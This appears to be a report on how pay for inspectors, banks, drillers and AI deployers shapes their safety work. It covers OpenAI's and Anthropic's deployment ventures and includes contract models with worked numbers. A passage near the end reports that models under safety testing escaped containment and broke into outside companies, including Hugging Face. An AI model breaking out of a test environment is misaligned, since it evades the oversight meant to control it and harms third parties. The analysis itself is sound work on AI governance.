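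Chile tried giving each local market for vehicle inspections to a single company. Barahona, Montero and Skorin found in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* that misreporting began as soon as inspection companies had to compete for customers. Having one company per market reduced approvals and produced a large, lasting fall in vehicle emissions, without making the service worse. The fall in emissions suggests that many of the extra failures were correct, rather than the result of a monopolist failing clean cars. The reform removed only the customer's ability to shop for an easy test, since companies could still compete to win a whole market. Randomly assigning the auditors in Gujarat likewise kept clients from choosing a lenient one.

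### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Holmström cites the Wells Fargo accounts as a distorted measure, and they also show how long such a distortion can go unnoticed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order against the bank (CFPB, 2016) describes the bank's own review of sales between May 2011 and July 2015. The review found that employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised, and might have funded them by moving customers' money without permission. About 85,000 of the accounts incurred fees totalling about $2 million.

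Only about one in eighteen of the suspect accounts at Wells Fargo cost the customer a fee, and the average fee was about $24. Most customers would have had little reason to complain, even if they noticed the account. Including credit cards, there were more than two million suspect accounts. The bank dismissed 5,300 employees, according to NAFCU's *Wells Fargo to pay $185M; 5,300 fired* (2016).

A second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2016), found that Wells Fargo had set sales goals and based incentive pay on sales. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The orders are strong evidence that misconduct was widespread, but they don't compare these branches with similar ones that had no targets. Weak supervision is the main alternative explanation for the misconduct. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*, the CFPB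 accepted that selling more products to existing customers is normal business but faulted the bank for failing to monitor its incentive schemes carefully enough.

Pay and supervision may both be to blame. The same targets might have done much less harm if the bank had called a random sample of customers each month to ask whether they wanted their new accounts.

### A safety bonus that missed the blowout

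On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died. Both companies measured safety and set goals for it, but they focused mostly on personal injuries rather than on preventing major accidents such as blowouts.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns frequent accidents, such as falls and dropped objects, that usually hurt one person, while process safety concerns rare failures of equipment and procedures that can destroy a whole site. A rig can have few falls and still be close to a blowout, so its injury rate is a poor measure of that risk.

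Transocean's 2009 bonus plan for senior managers weighted safety at 20%, financial results at 70% and the construction of new rigs at 10%. In 2010, safety counted for 25%. Half of that depended on the rate of recordable injuries, meaning those that needed more than minor first aid, and the other half on the potential severity of incidents. These figures come from a letter Transocean (2011) sent to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission.

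| Year | Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours | Potential severity rate | Deaths | Bonus decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 | Nothing for safety |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | No bonus at all |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | 67.4% of the safety target |

(The 2008 severity rate is Transocean's recalculation under the method it adopted in 2009; the original figure was 34.0. The 2010 deaths exclude two victims who worked for other companies.)

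Both safety measures improved every year while the number of deaths rose from two to four to nine. This could happen because deaths added little to either measure. Transocean's workforce worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable injuries. A death counted as one injury, the same as a cut that needed stitches, so nine deaths raised the rate by less than 0.05. The severity measure gave a death 30 points and an injury that needed only medical treatment 3 points. Even if Transocean scored each death separately, the nine deaths would have made up less than 4% of the year's 7,133 points.

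Transocean's formula would have paid executives 115% of their target for safety in 2010. The company claimed "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" in its original statement to shareholders, which the regulator quoted in correspondence with Transocean. The board's pay committee cancelled the half of the safety bonus tied to the injury rate but paid the half tied to severity. It had used its discretion more harshly in the two previous years, as the table shows. After a public outcry, Transocean's chief executive apologised and the executives gave their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

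About seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president wrote in an email that the company's supposedly forward-looking indicators were only different counts of incidents and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. The company also required everyone on the rig to submit a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour. Crew members complained that safety meetings discussed the number of cards rather than their contents, and that the daily quota produced pointless observations that diluted real concerns. A deployer whose client paid it for each incident report might also file pointless reports that dilute the serious ones.

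BP's targets for staff connected with the well similarly covered injury rates, training and compliance but gave little attention to process safety. The vice-president for drilling at the time had several targets for cutting costs but none for process safety. On the day of the blowout, executives were visiting the rig, partly to celebrate its low injury rate.

None of this proves that the bonuses caused the disaster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found poor communication, vague procedures and confusion between the two companies over who was managing which risks. The executives whose bonuses it criticised were far above the people who made many of the decisions that night. The board lists other sites that had low injury rates before a major accident, including BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. But the list leaves out sites that had low injury rates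 and no major accident, so it can't show how often the two kinds of safety diverge.

The case against the bonus holds whether or not it caused the blowout. If preventing falls and maintaining the blowout equipment compete for the same managers' attention, rewarding only fall prevention draws effort away from maintenance, as volume pay does from safety in the multitask model. Raising the safety weight from 20% to 50% would then have drawn away more. The investigators recommend measuring the condition of the defences themselves, for example by counting overdue inspections or timing a crew's response when fluid unexpectedly enters the well.

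The contract between an oil company and its driller can add to the pressure. The Safety Board cites a 2012–13 North Sea audit, which found that penalties for slow drilling were common and that companies gave little thought to how those penalties might affect a driller's decisions about safety.

Pellworth could make Transocean's mistake on a smaller scale. If the retailer paid a bonus for fewer complaints about rude or incorrect answers, the firm might make the assistant more polite and its delivery estimates more accurate without checking for stolen keys. The firm's safety score would keep improving until someone used a stolen key to write attack software.

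### How close these trades are to AI deployment

| Trade | Can the client or employer see the safety work? | When harm appears | Who bears most of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trucking | Partly, through logs and inspections | Often the same day | The driver and other road users |
| Mortgages | The paperwork, but not the judgement behind it | Months or years later | Borrowers and whoever holds the loan |
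| Vehicle tests | Only by testing the car again | Gradually, and hard to trace to one car | People who breathe the air |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, by asking customers | When a customer notices | Customers, then the bank |
| Offshore drilling | Yes, by inspecting equipment and procedures | After years without an accident | The crew, the coast and both companies |
| AI deployment | Logs and tests, but not how carefully anyone reads them | From seconds to never | Users and strangers, then the client |

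Volume pay may be less safe at a deployer than it looks in trucking, because a reviewer who skims transcripts is in no physical danger, unlike a driver who skips a brake inspection.

Outside AI testers most resemble the garages, since the customer choosing the tester wants a pass and the public bears much of the harm from an undeserved one. Offshore drilling is the closer comparison for a deployer guarding against catastrophic misuse, because frequent small errors reveal little about the risk of a rare large one. However, BP could pay for far more damage than a firm of forty people could.

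AI deployment has an advantage over most of these trades because software can record every conversation. Garages in New York had less room to be lenient once the test relied on the car's computer. Similarly, the retailer could use Pellworth's logs to check whether the assistant gave dangerous advice, as long as someone reads them. The logs would be less useful for finding out what a thief did with the attack software after the conversation ended.

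## What AI deployers are paid for in 2026, and what is reported of their safety work

Researchers have decades of records on trucking firms and garages but very few on AI deployers, which mostly keep their contracts private. Public information about how deployers are paid comes from company announcements, the entry rules of partner programmes, and press reports that often rest on unnamed sources. Most of it concerns investors and sales, and little of it covers who pays for monitoring or review.

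### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI launched its AI consulting arm in May 2026 to send engineers into other businesses to build AI systems. The private equity firm TPG is the lead outside investor, followed by Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that the investors put in $4 billion on top of a starting valuation of $10 billion, and that three consultancies (Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey) helped fund the company even though it may take work from them.

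The Deployment Company is only partly a third party, because OpenAI owns most of it and controls it. Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture* reports that OpenAI would hold shares with extra votes and lend the company some of its staff. That should make safety work easier to supervise, because OpenAI can ask its own people how carefully they tested a system, which it could not do at Pellworth.

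However, OpenAI also sells the models. Even if a client paid the Deployment Company a flat fee for its engineers, OpenAI, as the controlling owner, would still earn more if the client then used more tokens. Fiegerman and Singh, in *OpenAI finalises $10 billion joint venture with PE firms to deploy AI*, describe faster adoption as the goal of both this venture and a similar one at Anthropic, at a time when both laboratories were preparing to go public.

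The company did not disclose its prices or first customers at launch, according to WinBuzzer (2026). The Financial Times expected most clients to be businesses that the investors already own. OpenAI counts more than 2,000 businesses linked to its investment and consulting partners. TechInformed reports that Bain's private equity clients will get priority access to joint projects. A business whose owner has also invested in the deployer may find it awkward to complain about careless work, although the owner would lose money on both investments if the work caused serious harm.

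OpenAI's announcement says that a typical job starts with a search for where AI could create the most value. The client's managers help choose a few of these areas, and the engineers then design, build, test and launch the systems inside the client's organisation. The announcement sets no minimum for testing and does not say who will monitor the systems after the engineers leave.

The best-documented example of checking comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank that is also one of the investors. 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that an OpenAI engineer helped the bank with a tool for analysing credit risk. The engineer added AI agents to review the output of other agents, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The bank had an obvious reason to pay for this review, because it loses money on bad credit decisions. The example offers little evidence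 about harms to outsiders, and at 80% accuracy the tool still needs people to check it.

The company has grown quickly by buying other firms. Its first purchase, Tomoro, added about 150 engineers and specialists. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) reports a second deal in July that would add hundreds more. Each firm has its own habits of testing and review, and senior staff have to reconcile these while the company is also looking for clients. In the multitask model, this is a period of high effort substitution, when effort spent on one task leaves less for the other.

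### What a guaranteed return would do

The investors' own pay is disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic* recounts a March 2026 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was offering private equity firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and early access to new models. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had guaranteed 17.5% a year for five years, and quoted a person with knowledge of the plans who called this "a floor". Reuters could not confirm the Financial Times report, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*. OpenAI's launch announcement does not mention a guarantee.

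Other outlets describe the terms differently. Axios reports a guaranteed minimum and a cap on the investors' profits. Private Equity Wire calls the figure a "targeted minimum annual return", which could mean nobody has to make up a shortfall. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) treats the guarantee as confirmed and concludes that OpenAI must pay if the venture falls short.

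Suppose The Next Web is right, and the investors paid $4 billion for two-sevenths of a company worth $14 billion. With compounding, OpenAI would owe them about $9 billion after five years. Their shares would be worth that much only if the company were worth about $31 billion by then. If it were worth $20 billion, the shares would be worth $5.7 billion and OpenAI would have to add about $3.2 billion.

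The investors would then have little reason to press for growth while the company is worth less than $31 billion, since they would receive the guaranteed $9 billion regardless. OpenAI, which controls the company and can act on the incentive, would have more reason to pursue growth. If it holds the other five-sevenths, it normally gains 71 cents from each extra dollar of company value. Below $31 billion, it would gain the full dollar, because the extra dollar also reduces what it owes the investors by 29 cents.

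OpenAI would also bear the full loss whenever an accident reduced the company's value. A guarantee could therefore make OpenAI more careful about accidents that drive clients away within the five years. It would not make OpenAI more careful about harm to strangers for which the company never pays, or harm that appears after the five years.

The 17.5% return could encourage care or discourage it, depending on who owes the money. The reports don't rule out an arrangement in which the Deployment Company itself pays the investors first and OpenAI keeps whatever is left. For example, a cautious plan might make the company worth $8 billion for certain, while a reckless one gives an even chance of $14 billion or nothing. If OpenAI has guaranteed the return, it will prefer the cautious plan, which is worth more on average ($8 billion against $7 billion). If the company pays the investors first, the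 cautious plan leaves OpenAI with nothing, because the investors take all $8 billion, while the reckless plan gives OpenAI an even chance of about $5 billion.

These effects are largest if the company struggles to reach the promised return, and the guarantee stops mattering if the company does very well. Some investors OpenAI approached doubted that such ventures would earn enough to cover their costs and the guarantee, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI is reportedly offering 17.5% guaranteed returns to attract private equity investment* (2026). Engineers respond to their own salaries and bonuses, so a manager who wants growth would have to pass the pressure on through those.

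### Ode with Anthropic

Anthropic set up its counterpart, Ode, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Investing News Network's *Anthropic, Blackstone, and Hellman & Friedman Introduce Ode with Anthropic* (2026), which carries the July launch announcement, calls it a standalone company. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* reports that Ode had $1.5 billion in backing and about 100 engineers, and that it uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models where it can't. That freedom makes it somewhat more independent than a seller of one laboratory's models. Even so, Hornstein, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, links Ode's first acquisition since its launch to a wish to increase businesses' use of Claude.

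When Anthropic announced the venture in May, *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it to a new type of company that would sell outcomes instead of software. Outcome pay still seems to have been mostly a goal in November, when The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that Ode wanted clients to pay for results, and that private equity firms and laboratories were still working out how to charge for such ventures. The rest of that article is behind a paywall.

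Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) summarises the article in French. Software writes Le Fil IA's summaries and publishes them before anyone reads them, so these details need confirmation. According to the summary, Ode has several dozen clients, and most pay it a fixed fee to build and launch a custom tool. Fewer than 10% pay performance bonuses, a share that Ode wants to raise. All the clients that Blackstone owns pay fixed fees.

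If this is accurate, most of Ode's income does not rise with the number of tokens its clients use. This avoids the problem with volume pay, but the fee covers only the work up to the launch, after which the client owns the software. Unless the contract provides for it, nobody pays Ode to monitor the software afterward. Another week of testing before the launch also earns Ode nothing, and it keeps engineers from the next client when, according to Le Fil IA, a shortage of engineers is the main limit on the company's growth.

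A client that owns the software can also sell it to companies the deployer doesn't work with. LogicGate, which makes risk and compliance software, reportedly paid Ode a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an AI agent that helps it bring new customers on board. That work used to take 120 days and now takes 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent and sells it to other companies. If the agent fails at one of them, Ode may have no contract with that company and no duty to investigate the failure.

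The performance bonuses usually depend on EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) in one division of the client's business, according to Le Fil IA. Ode agrees the target only after the client has signed and an exploratory phase has produced enough data to set a baseline. Hyde, a competitor, ties nearly half its contract revenue to results such as car sales targets. EBITDA and car sales are easy to find in a client's accounts, but neither figure would reflect a near miss or a warning that nobody followed up.

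### What partner programmes reward

The laboratories also pay firms they do not own. OpenAI announced $150 million for a network of partners that would build, sell and deliver its products. Its head of partnerships told CRN that the money would go towards training, service delivery, offsetting partners' costs and marketing (*OpenAI's New Partner Network*). OpenAI also wanted 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. Spending the whole sum on them would come to $500 each, which does not buy much training in testing systems or handling incidents.

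Partners can rise through three tiers: Select, Advanced and Elite. CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know* lists four criteria for promotion: sales performance, technical capability, joint selling with OpenAI, and deployment experience. None is explicitly about safety, though technical capability and deployment experience could include testing and monitoring, depending on how OpenAI judges them. Partners can also earn a specialisation in cybersecurity, which may help them win clients who care about security, but it certifies a firm's ability rather than the care it took on past work.

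Tiers can create very strong incentives near a threshold, which is also why Holmström's saleswoman with a monthly target behaves oddly at the end of the month. Suppose a laboratory pays Pellworth 5% of its clients' yearly token spending, rising to 10% of the whole amount once that spending reaches $500,000. (These terms are invented.) Pellworth earns $24,500 at $490,000 of spending and $50,000 at $500,000, so the last $10,000, about one month of the furniture retailer's usage, brings in $25,500. If the retailer asks in December for the assistant to judge which shoppers may pay by instalments, Pellworth will find it hard to refuse.

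Anthropic announced a partner programme in March 2026, and its fees to partners have since become one of its larger costs. The cloud companies have run such programmes for much longer. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to resellers at a discount, so a reseller's margin grows with its clients' usage. Microsoft's terms in 2025 gave resellers a credit, commonly 15%, on eligible cloud services that they managed for a client, provided they had administrative access to the client's account. The credit grew with volume, and the condition did not cover how the reseller used its access.

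Microsoft's one relevant rule for these resellers requires their staff to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password, which makes accounts harder to steal. Because the rule is a condition of taking part, a reseller that meets the minimum gains nothing from doing more. This kind of rule also suits only tasks that software can verify, and software can't verify that someone has read carefully.

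### Safety duties that come without pay

The laboratories impose most of their safety requirements through usage policies, which customers must accept to get access. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment and medicine without human review. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review output that affects consumers in several similar fields, and requires the customer to disclose that AI is involved.

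If Pellworth took the instalment job, human review would cost far more than any commission could cover. Suppose shoppers make 5,000 applications a month and each takes a reviewer three minutes. That is 250 hours of review, or $10,000 at $40 an hour. At ten cents an application, the tokens cost $500, and a 10% commission on them is $50. The retailer's fee would have to cover the review, and the retailer may not want to pay that much if a competing deployer promises the same service for less.

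Pellworth could also cut the review to one minute and save about $6,700 a month. The laboratory can punish this by closing Pellworth's account, but it can't watch the reviewers work. If losing the account would cost Pellworth $500,000 and the chance of discovery is 1% a month, the expected penalty is $5,000 a month, so a firm that looked only at the money would cut the review. If the laboratory could raise the chance of discovery to 2%, for example by asking for review records from a few customers each month, the expected penalty would be $10,000 a month, which is more than the saving.

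The policies still do some good. A conscientious employee can cite them when a client asks for a shortcut, and they rule out uses that are easy to recognise from the traffic.

### Prices per token, per resolution and per result

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That year Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charged 99 cents for each conversation its assistant resolved. Salesforce launched its own assistants in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not they solved the problem. Prices for wider business results, such as the bonuses at Ode, vary by contract.

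At the GPT-5 prices, one of Pellworth's ten-cent conversations might contain 40,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. The input is large because the software resends its instructions and the conversation so far with every new question. If Pellworth adds 4,000 tokens of needless instructions, a conversation with eight exchanges uses another 32,000 input tokens and costs four cents more. With a 30% markup, Pellworth earns an extra $1,200 a month and the retailer pays an extra $5,200. (Laboratories often discount repeated input, which would reduce both figures.) The shopper wouldn't notice the added instructions, and the retailer would have to read them to find out.

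A price per resolution removes that temptation, because Pellworth now pays for the tokens itself. It creates others, which depend on how the contract defines a resolution. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for anything more. Some customers who leave are satisfied, but others have given up. Pellworth could also close conversations early, so that shoppers with follow-up questions have to start new ones. If it did this to a tenth of the 70,000 conversations the assistant resolves each month, it could bill for 7,000 more resolutions and earn $2,800.

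When a deployer is paid a share of savings, wrongly refusing refunds may be the easiest way to inflate them. If the retailer pays Pellworth 20% of whatever the assistant saves the customer-service department, honest savings of $50,000 a month earn Pellworth $10,000. If the assistant then wrongly refuses 500 refunds averaging $60, shoppers lose $30,000, the department appears to save that amount, and Pellworth earns another $6,000.

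The starting point can also be manipulated. Suppose the department costs $200,000 in December and $170,000 in an ordinary month. If the two firms measure savings from December, Pellworth collects $6,000 in every ordinary month even if its work saves nothing. A deployer that gathers the data before the parties agree on a target, as Ode reportedly does, is in a good position to know which month would earn it the most. The client can protect itself by basing the starting point on a full year of costs.

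An EBITDA bonus can also reward a deployer for replacing human reviewers with software, even if the software costs just as much and catches fewer mistakes. Reviewers' wages reduce EBITDA in full. But if the client's accountants treat custom software as an asset, they spread its cost over several years as amortisation, which EBITDA leaves out. If a bad answer leads to a court settlement two years later, the deployer will already have its bonus.

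How Pellworth charges also affects how much it wants to catch a thief. Suppose someone steals its access key and uses $5,000 of tokens in a month. The table assumes that under the savings contract, the retailer pays for tokens and subtracts their cost from the savings.

| Price | Pellworth's monthly earnings after tokens | A way to inflate them | Gain from inflating | Effect of the thief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
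| Tokens plus 30% | $3,000 | Needless instructions | $1,200 | Gains $1,500, if the retailer pays the bill |
| 40 cents per settled conversation | $18,000 | Closing conversations early | $2,800 | Loses $5,000 |
| 20% of savings | $10,000 | Refusing valid refunds | $6,000 | Loses $1,000 |

Earnings here exclude wages. If Pellworth charges a markup on tokens, it makes money from a stolen key until the retailer questions its bill. If it charges per settled conversation, it has a strong reason to watch for unusual traffic, but each reviewer who steps in costs it 40 cents. No pricing method is safest for every task, so a retailer should first decide which failure worries it most. A retailer most worried about key theft can make Pellworth pay for the tokens, while one most worried about bad advice should avoid paying only for conversations that no human touched.

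### Medicare's payment for averted spending

The US government is trying a contract much like the one for refunds, on a far larger scale. Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Under its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model, Medicare hires technology companies to check requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, before it pays for them. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, planned to run the model in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. The companies use AI alongside human clinicians, though not necessarily frontier models.

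Each company earns a share of the spending that its reviews avert, and the agency adjusts the payment for quality. If the adjustment multiplies the payment, the formula in outline is

payment = s × A × Q

where s is the company's share, A is the averted spending and Q is the quality adjustment.

Under the design's safeguards, a licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request, doctors can resubmit a refused request with more evidence, and patients keep their right to appeal. Groups representing doctors and hospitals, and some members of Congress, have nevertheless objected that companies would profit by refusing care that patients need.

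The company gains from a wrong refusal if it raises averted spending (A) by a larger percentage than it lowers the quality adjustment (Q). If a company that has averted $10 million wrongly refuses 20 treatments worth $5,000 each, and those refusals stand, averted spending rises by $100,000, or 1%. The company gains unless the refusals also lower the quality adjustment by about 1%. An adjustment based mainly on how quickly the company answers and how doctors rate the service could easily fail to reflect 20 wrong refusals among thousands of decisions.

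This comparison does not depend on the company's share, s. Cutting s from 20% to 10% would halve what the company earns from a wrong refusal, but the refusal would still be profitable unless carrying it out cost more than the smaller reward. Re-examining a random sample of refusals and lowering Q sharply for each mistake would do more good. Resubmission also helps, because a refusal that the doctor gets reversed should avert no spending, but it helps least with patients whose doctors are too busy to try again.

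WISeR is still a useful precedent for AI contracts because it includes a quality measure in the payment formula and keeps a person responsible for refusals. The lesson for the retailer is that the quality measure has to respond to the specific harm the rest of the formula rewards, such as refusing valid refunds.

### Outside testers and the laboratories they depend on

Testing can itself cause harm if a model escapes its closed test environment. Meta and Google have described incidents in 2026 in which models being tested by a contractor, Irregular, reached outside companies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing.

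Containment, which is part of safety work, failed in all these cases, but the failures do not show that pay was the cause. A tester on a generous flat fee can also misconfigure a network, and a capable model may find an opening that careful people overlooked. To blame the form of pay, one would want evidence that someone cut short the checks on the test environment to finish more evaluations, or that contractors paid on different terms had different failure rates.

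The evidence that testers depend on the laboratories is more direct. Laboratories voluntarily let outsiders examine unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing periods and limited access. Some testers told Axios that they now had days to test a model, when they once had weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

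Cutting testing time matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, and the usage limit allows a tester 200 runs a day. The tester has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in fifteen days, but only a 45% chance in three days, so even a tester who reports honestly would more likely than not miss the danger in the shorter test.

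A thorough test can also cost more than the fee allows. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Under a fixed fee of $200,000, buying three would use up most of the fee or exceed it. One laboratory dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper for the tester but would put at risk anyone whose software the model attacked.

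The problem of access resembles the one in Gujarat, where plants chose the auditors who measured their pollution. But an auditor the plant disliked could still have located the source of the pollution, whereas a tester without access has no model to examine. Paying testers from an independent fund would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the laboratory would still control access.

Some testers want to start testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, and that public release is no longer the most important barrier. If he is right, testers will need longer access to models that the laboratories guard even more closely than those awaiting release. That would give testers still more reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

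## Contracts that pay for safety work directly

Most known AI contracts and partner programmes in 2026 require safety work without paying for it. A client or laboratory could instead pay according to a measure of safety, make pay for volume depend on that measure, or inspect at random and withhold the fee from a firm that skimped on safety work. It could also assign the safety work to people who are paid separately, or provide money and staff time reserved for it. Each option requires the payer to observe something, and a deployer can learn to produce whatever the payer observes.

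### A second pay rate, for safety

In the two-task model, Pellworth chooses volume effort v and safety effort s, and the retailer pays β for each unit of volume. Suppose the retailer now also has a measure of safety, equal to s plus noise, and pays γ for each unit of it. Pellworth already had a private benefit m from each unit of safety, so its return on safety rises to m + γ. It makes the following as large as possible:

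βv + (m + γ)s − ½(v² + s²) − kvs

As before, it raises each kind of effort until the last unit costs what it brings in:

β = v + ks

m + γ = s + kv

Solving the pair gives

v = (β − k(m + γ))/(1 − k²)

s = (m + γ − kβ)/(1 − k²)

The retailer can count volume exactly, so only the safety pay is risky. Let N be Pellworth's risk aversion times the variance of the noise in the safety measure. The risk premium is then ½Nγ².

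If the retailer raises β by a little, v rises by 1/(1 − k²) for each unit of increase, and each extra unit of v adds p − β to the total surplus. Meanwhile s falls by k/(1 − k²), and each lost unit costs b − γ, the part of safety's value to the retailer that Pellworth is not paid for. At the best β, the two effects cancel:

p − β = k(b − γ)

Raising γ does the opposite. Safety effort rises, volume effort falls, and the risk premium grows by Nγ. At the best γ,

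(b − γ) − k(p − β) = Nγ(1 − k²)

Putting the first condition into the second turns its left side into (b − γ)(1 − k²). The factor 1 − k² then drops out, leaving b − γ = Nγ, so the best rates are

γ* = b/(1 + N)

β* = p − k(b − γ*)

The safety rate is the one that the old one-task theory would recommend. The volume rate is the full value of volume, minus k for each unit of safety value that the safety rate leaves unpaid. With the same numbers as before (p = b = 1, k = 0.5, m = 0.6), the results are:

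| Safety measure | N | Volume rate β | Safety rate γ | Volume effort v | Safety effort s | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.47 | 1.31 |
| Noisy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Useless | Infinite | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

If safety is measured poorly, pay for volume should therefore be weaker too. A retailer that can barely tell careful review from skimming should pay less for each settled conversation, even though it can count settled conversations perfectly. If it finds a better measure of safety, it can raise the rates for both safety and volume.

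Adding even a noisy measure (moving from the last row to the middle one) closes half of the gap to full cooperation, far more than choosing the right volume rate did. But the retailer has to be cautious about how much pay it ties to a noisy measure. If it set both rates at 1 when N is 1, the risk premium would cancel the whole gain, and the surplus would be 0.81 again.

A global consultancy may not care about noise in one contract, but it can still pad the measure, for instance by running hundreds of easy tests. Suppose each unit of padding raises the measure as much as a unit of real safety work, the total cost of padding is half the square of the number of units, and padding doesn't interfere with other tasks. The firm then pads until the last unit costs γ, which wastes ½γ². This waste equals the risk premium when N is 1, so the best rates are again 0.75 and 0.5, even for a firm that doesn't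 mind risk.

The formulas assume that Pellworth does some of each kind of work. If m is below about 0.37 and the safety measure is useless, the retailer does better by paying Pellworth the full value of volume and getting no safety effort from it. A retailer whose contractor cares this little about safety should look for someone else to do the safety work.

The retailer could measure the reviewers' work by planting 50 errors a month in the transcripts and paying for each one that Pellworth's reviewers catch. If they catch 60% on average, chance alone will put their monthly score below 53% or above 67% in about one month in three. Planting 200 errors a month would halve that spread.

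Such a measure covers only one safety task, so it could go wrong in the same way as Transocean's injury bonus. The closest real trial is the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, where auditors reported more pollution once their pay depended on matching the back-checks. Those checks worked because someone could measure the same chimney again and get a right answer. The retailer can recheck a transcript, but it can't recheck how well Pellworth would respond to an attack that hasn't happened.

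### A bonus, a multiplier or a gate

Pellworth earns a bonus at rate γ on top of its volume pay. The retailer could instead multiply the volume pay by the safety score, or pay for volume only if the score reaches a minimum (a gate).

Suppose the assistant settles 70,000 conversations in a month at 40 cents each, and the retailer multiplies the resulting $28,000 by the share of planted errors that the reviewers catch. Raising that share from 80% to 90% earns Pellworth another $2,800. If traffic doubles, the same improvement earns $5,600, just when the reviewers are busiest. If the retailer raises the fee to 50 cents, the improvement earns $3,500 at the original volume of traffic.

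With an added bonus, the reward for safety stays the same while the reward for volume grows, so a higher volume rate draws effort away from review. A multiplier makes the two rewards rise together, but it gives little incentive on small jobs. A trial project that bills $1,000 a month would gain only $100 from the same improvement, so a fixed bonus or a paid test plan suits it better.

The multiplier also has to apply to all of the deployer's volume-based pay. If the laboratory pays Pellworth a separate commission on tokens, poor work by the reviewers won't reduce that income.

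Gates give very strong incentives near the threshold and almost none elsewhere, since a firm that is sure to pass or sure to fail has little reason to try harder that month. Noise also makes them unfair. Suppose Pellworth must catch at least 40 of 50 planted errors each month to be paid. A firm that catches 85% on average would lose its whole fee about one month in eight, while one that averages 75% would be paid about one month in four. Judging the firm once a quarter, on 150 errors, lowers those chances to roughly 4% and 9%, but then three months' pay depends on one result.

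A gate works best for duties that are either met or not, such as keeping six months of logs or having a named reviewer on duty, while a multiplier suits work that can be done more or less well. Both give the retailer a reason to score harshly, since every lost point saves it money, so Pellworth will want a third party to do the scoring. Medicare's WISeR model already adjusts its payments for quality.

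### Security in Microsoft's bonuses

Microsoft has tied senior leaders' bonuses partly to cybersecurity since 2024. After a US government board reported on a 2023 cyberattack, the company published a memo, *Prioritizing security above all else*, telling staff to put security first. From 1 July 2024, a third of each senior leader's individual evaluation for the bonus would depend on cybersecurity, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024). According to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*, the pay committee of Microsoft's board would judge the work, with an opinion from an outside party the company did not name.

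The amounts appear in Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, a yearly document that tells shareholders about executive pay. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had a target cash bonus of $7.5 million. Financial results determined 70% of it, and security, culture, and products and customers determined 10% each. The board awarded him 140% of the security portion, out of a possible 200%, which came to about $1.05 million of his $9.56 million bonus.

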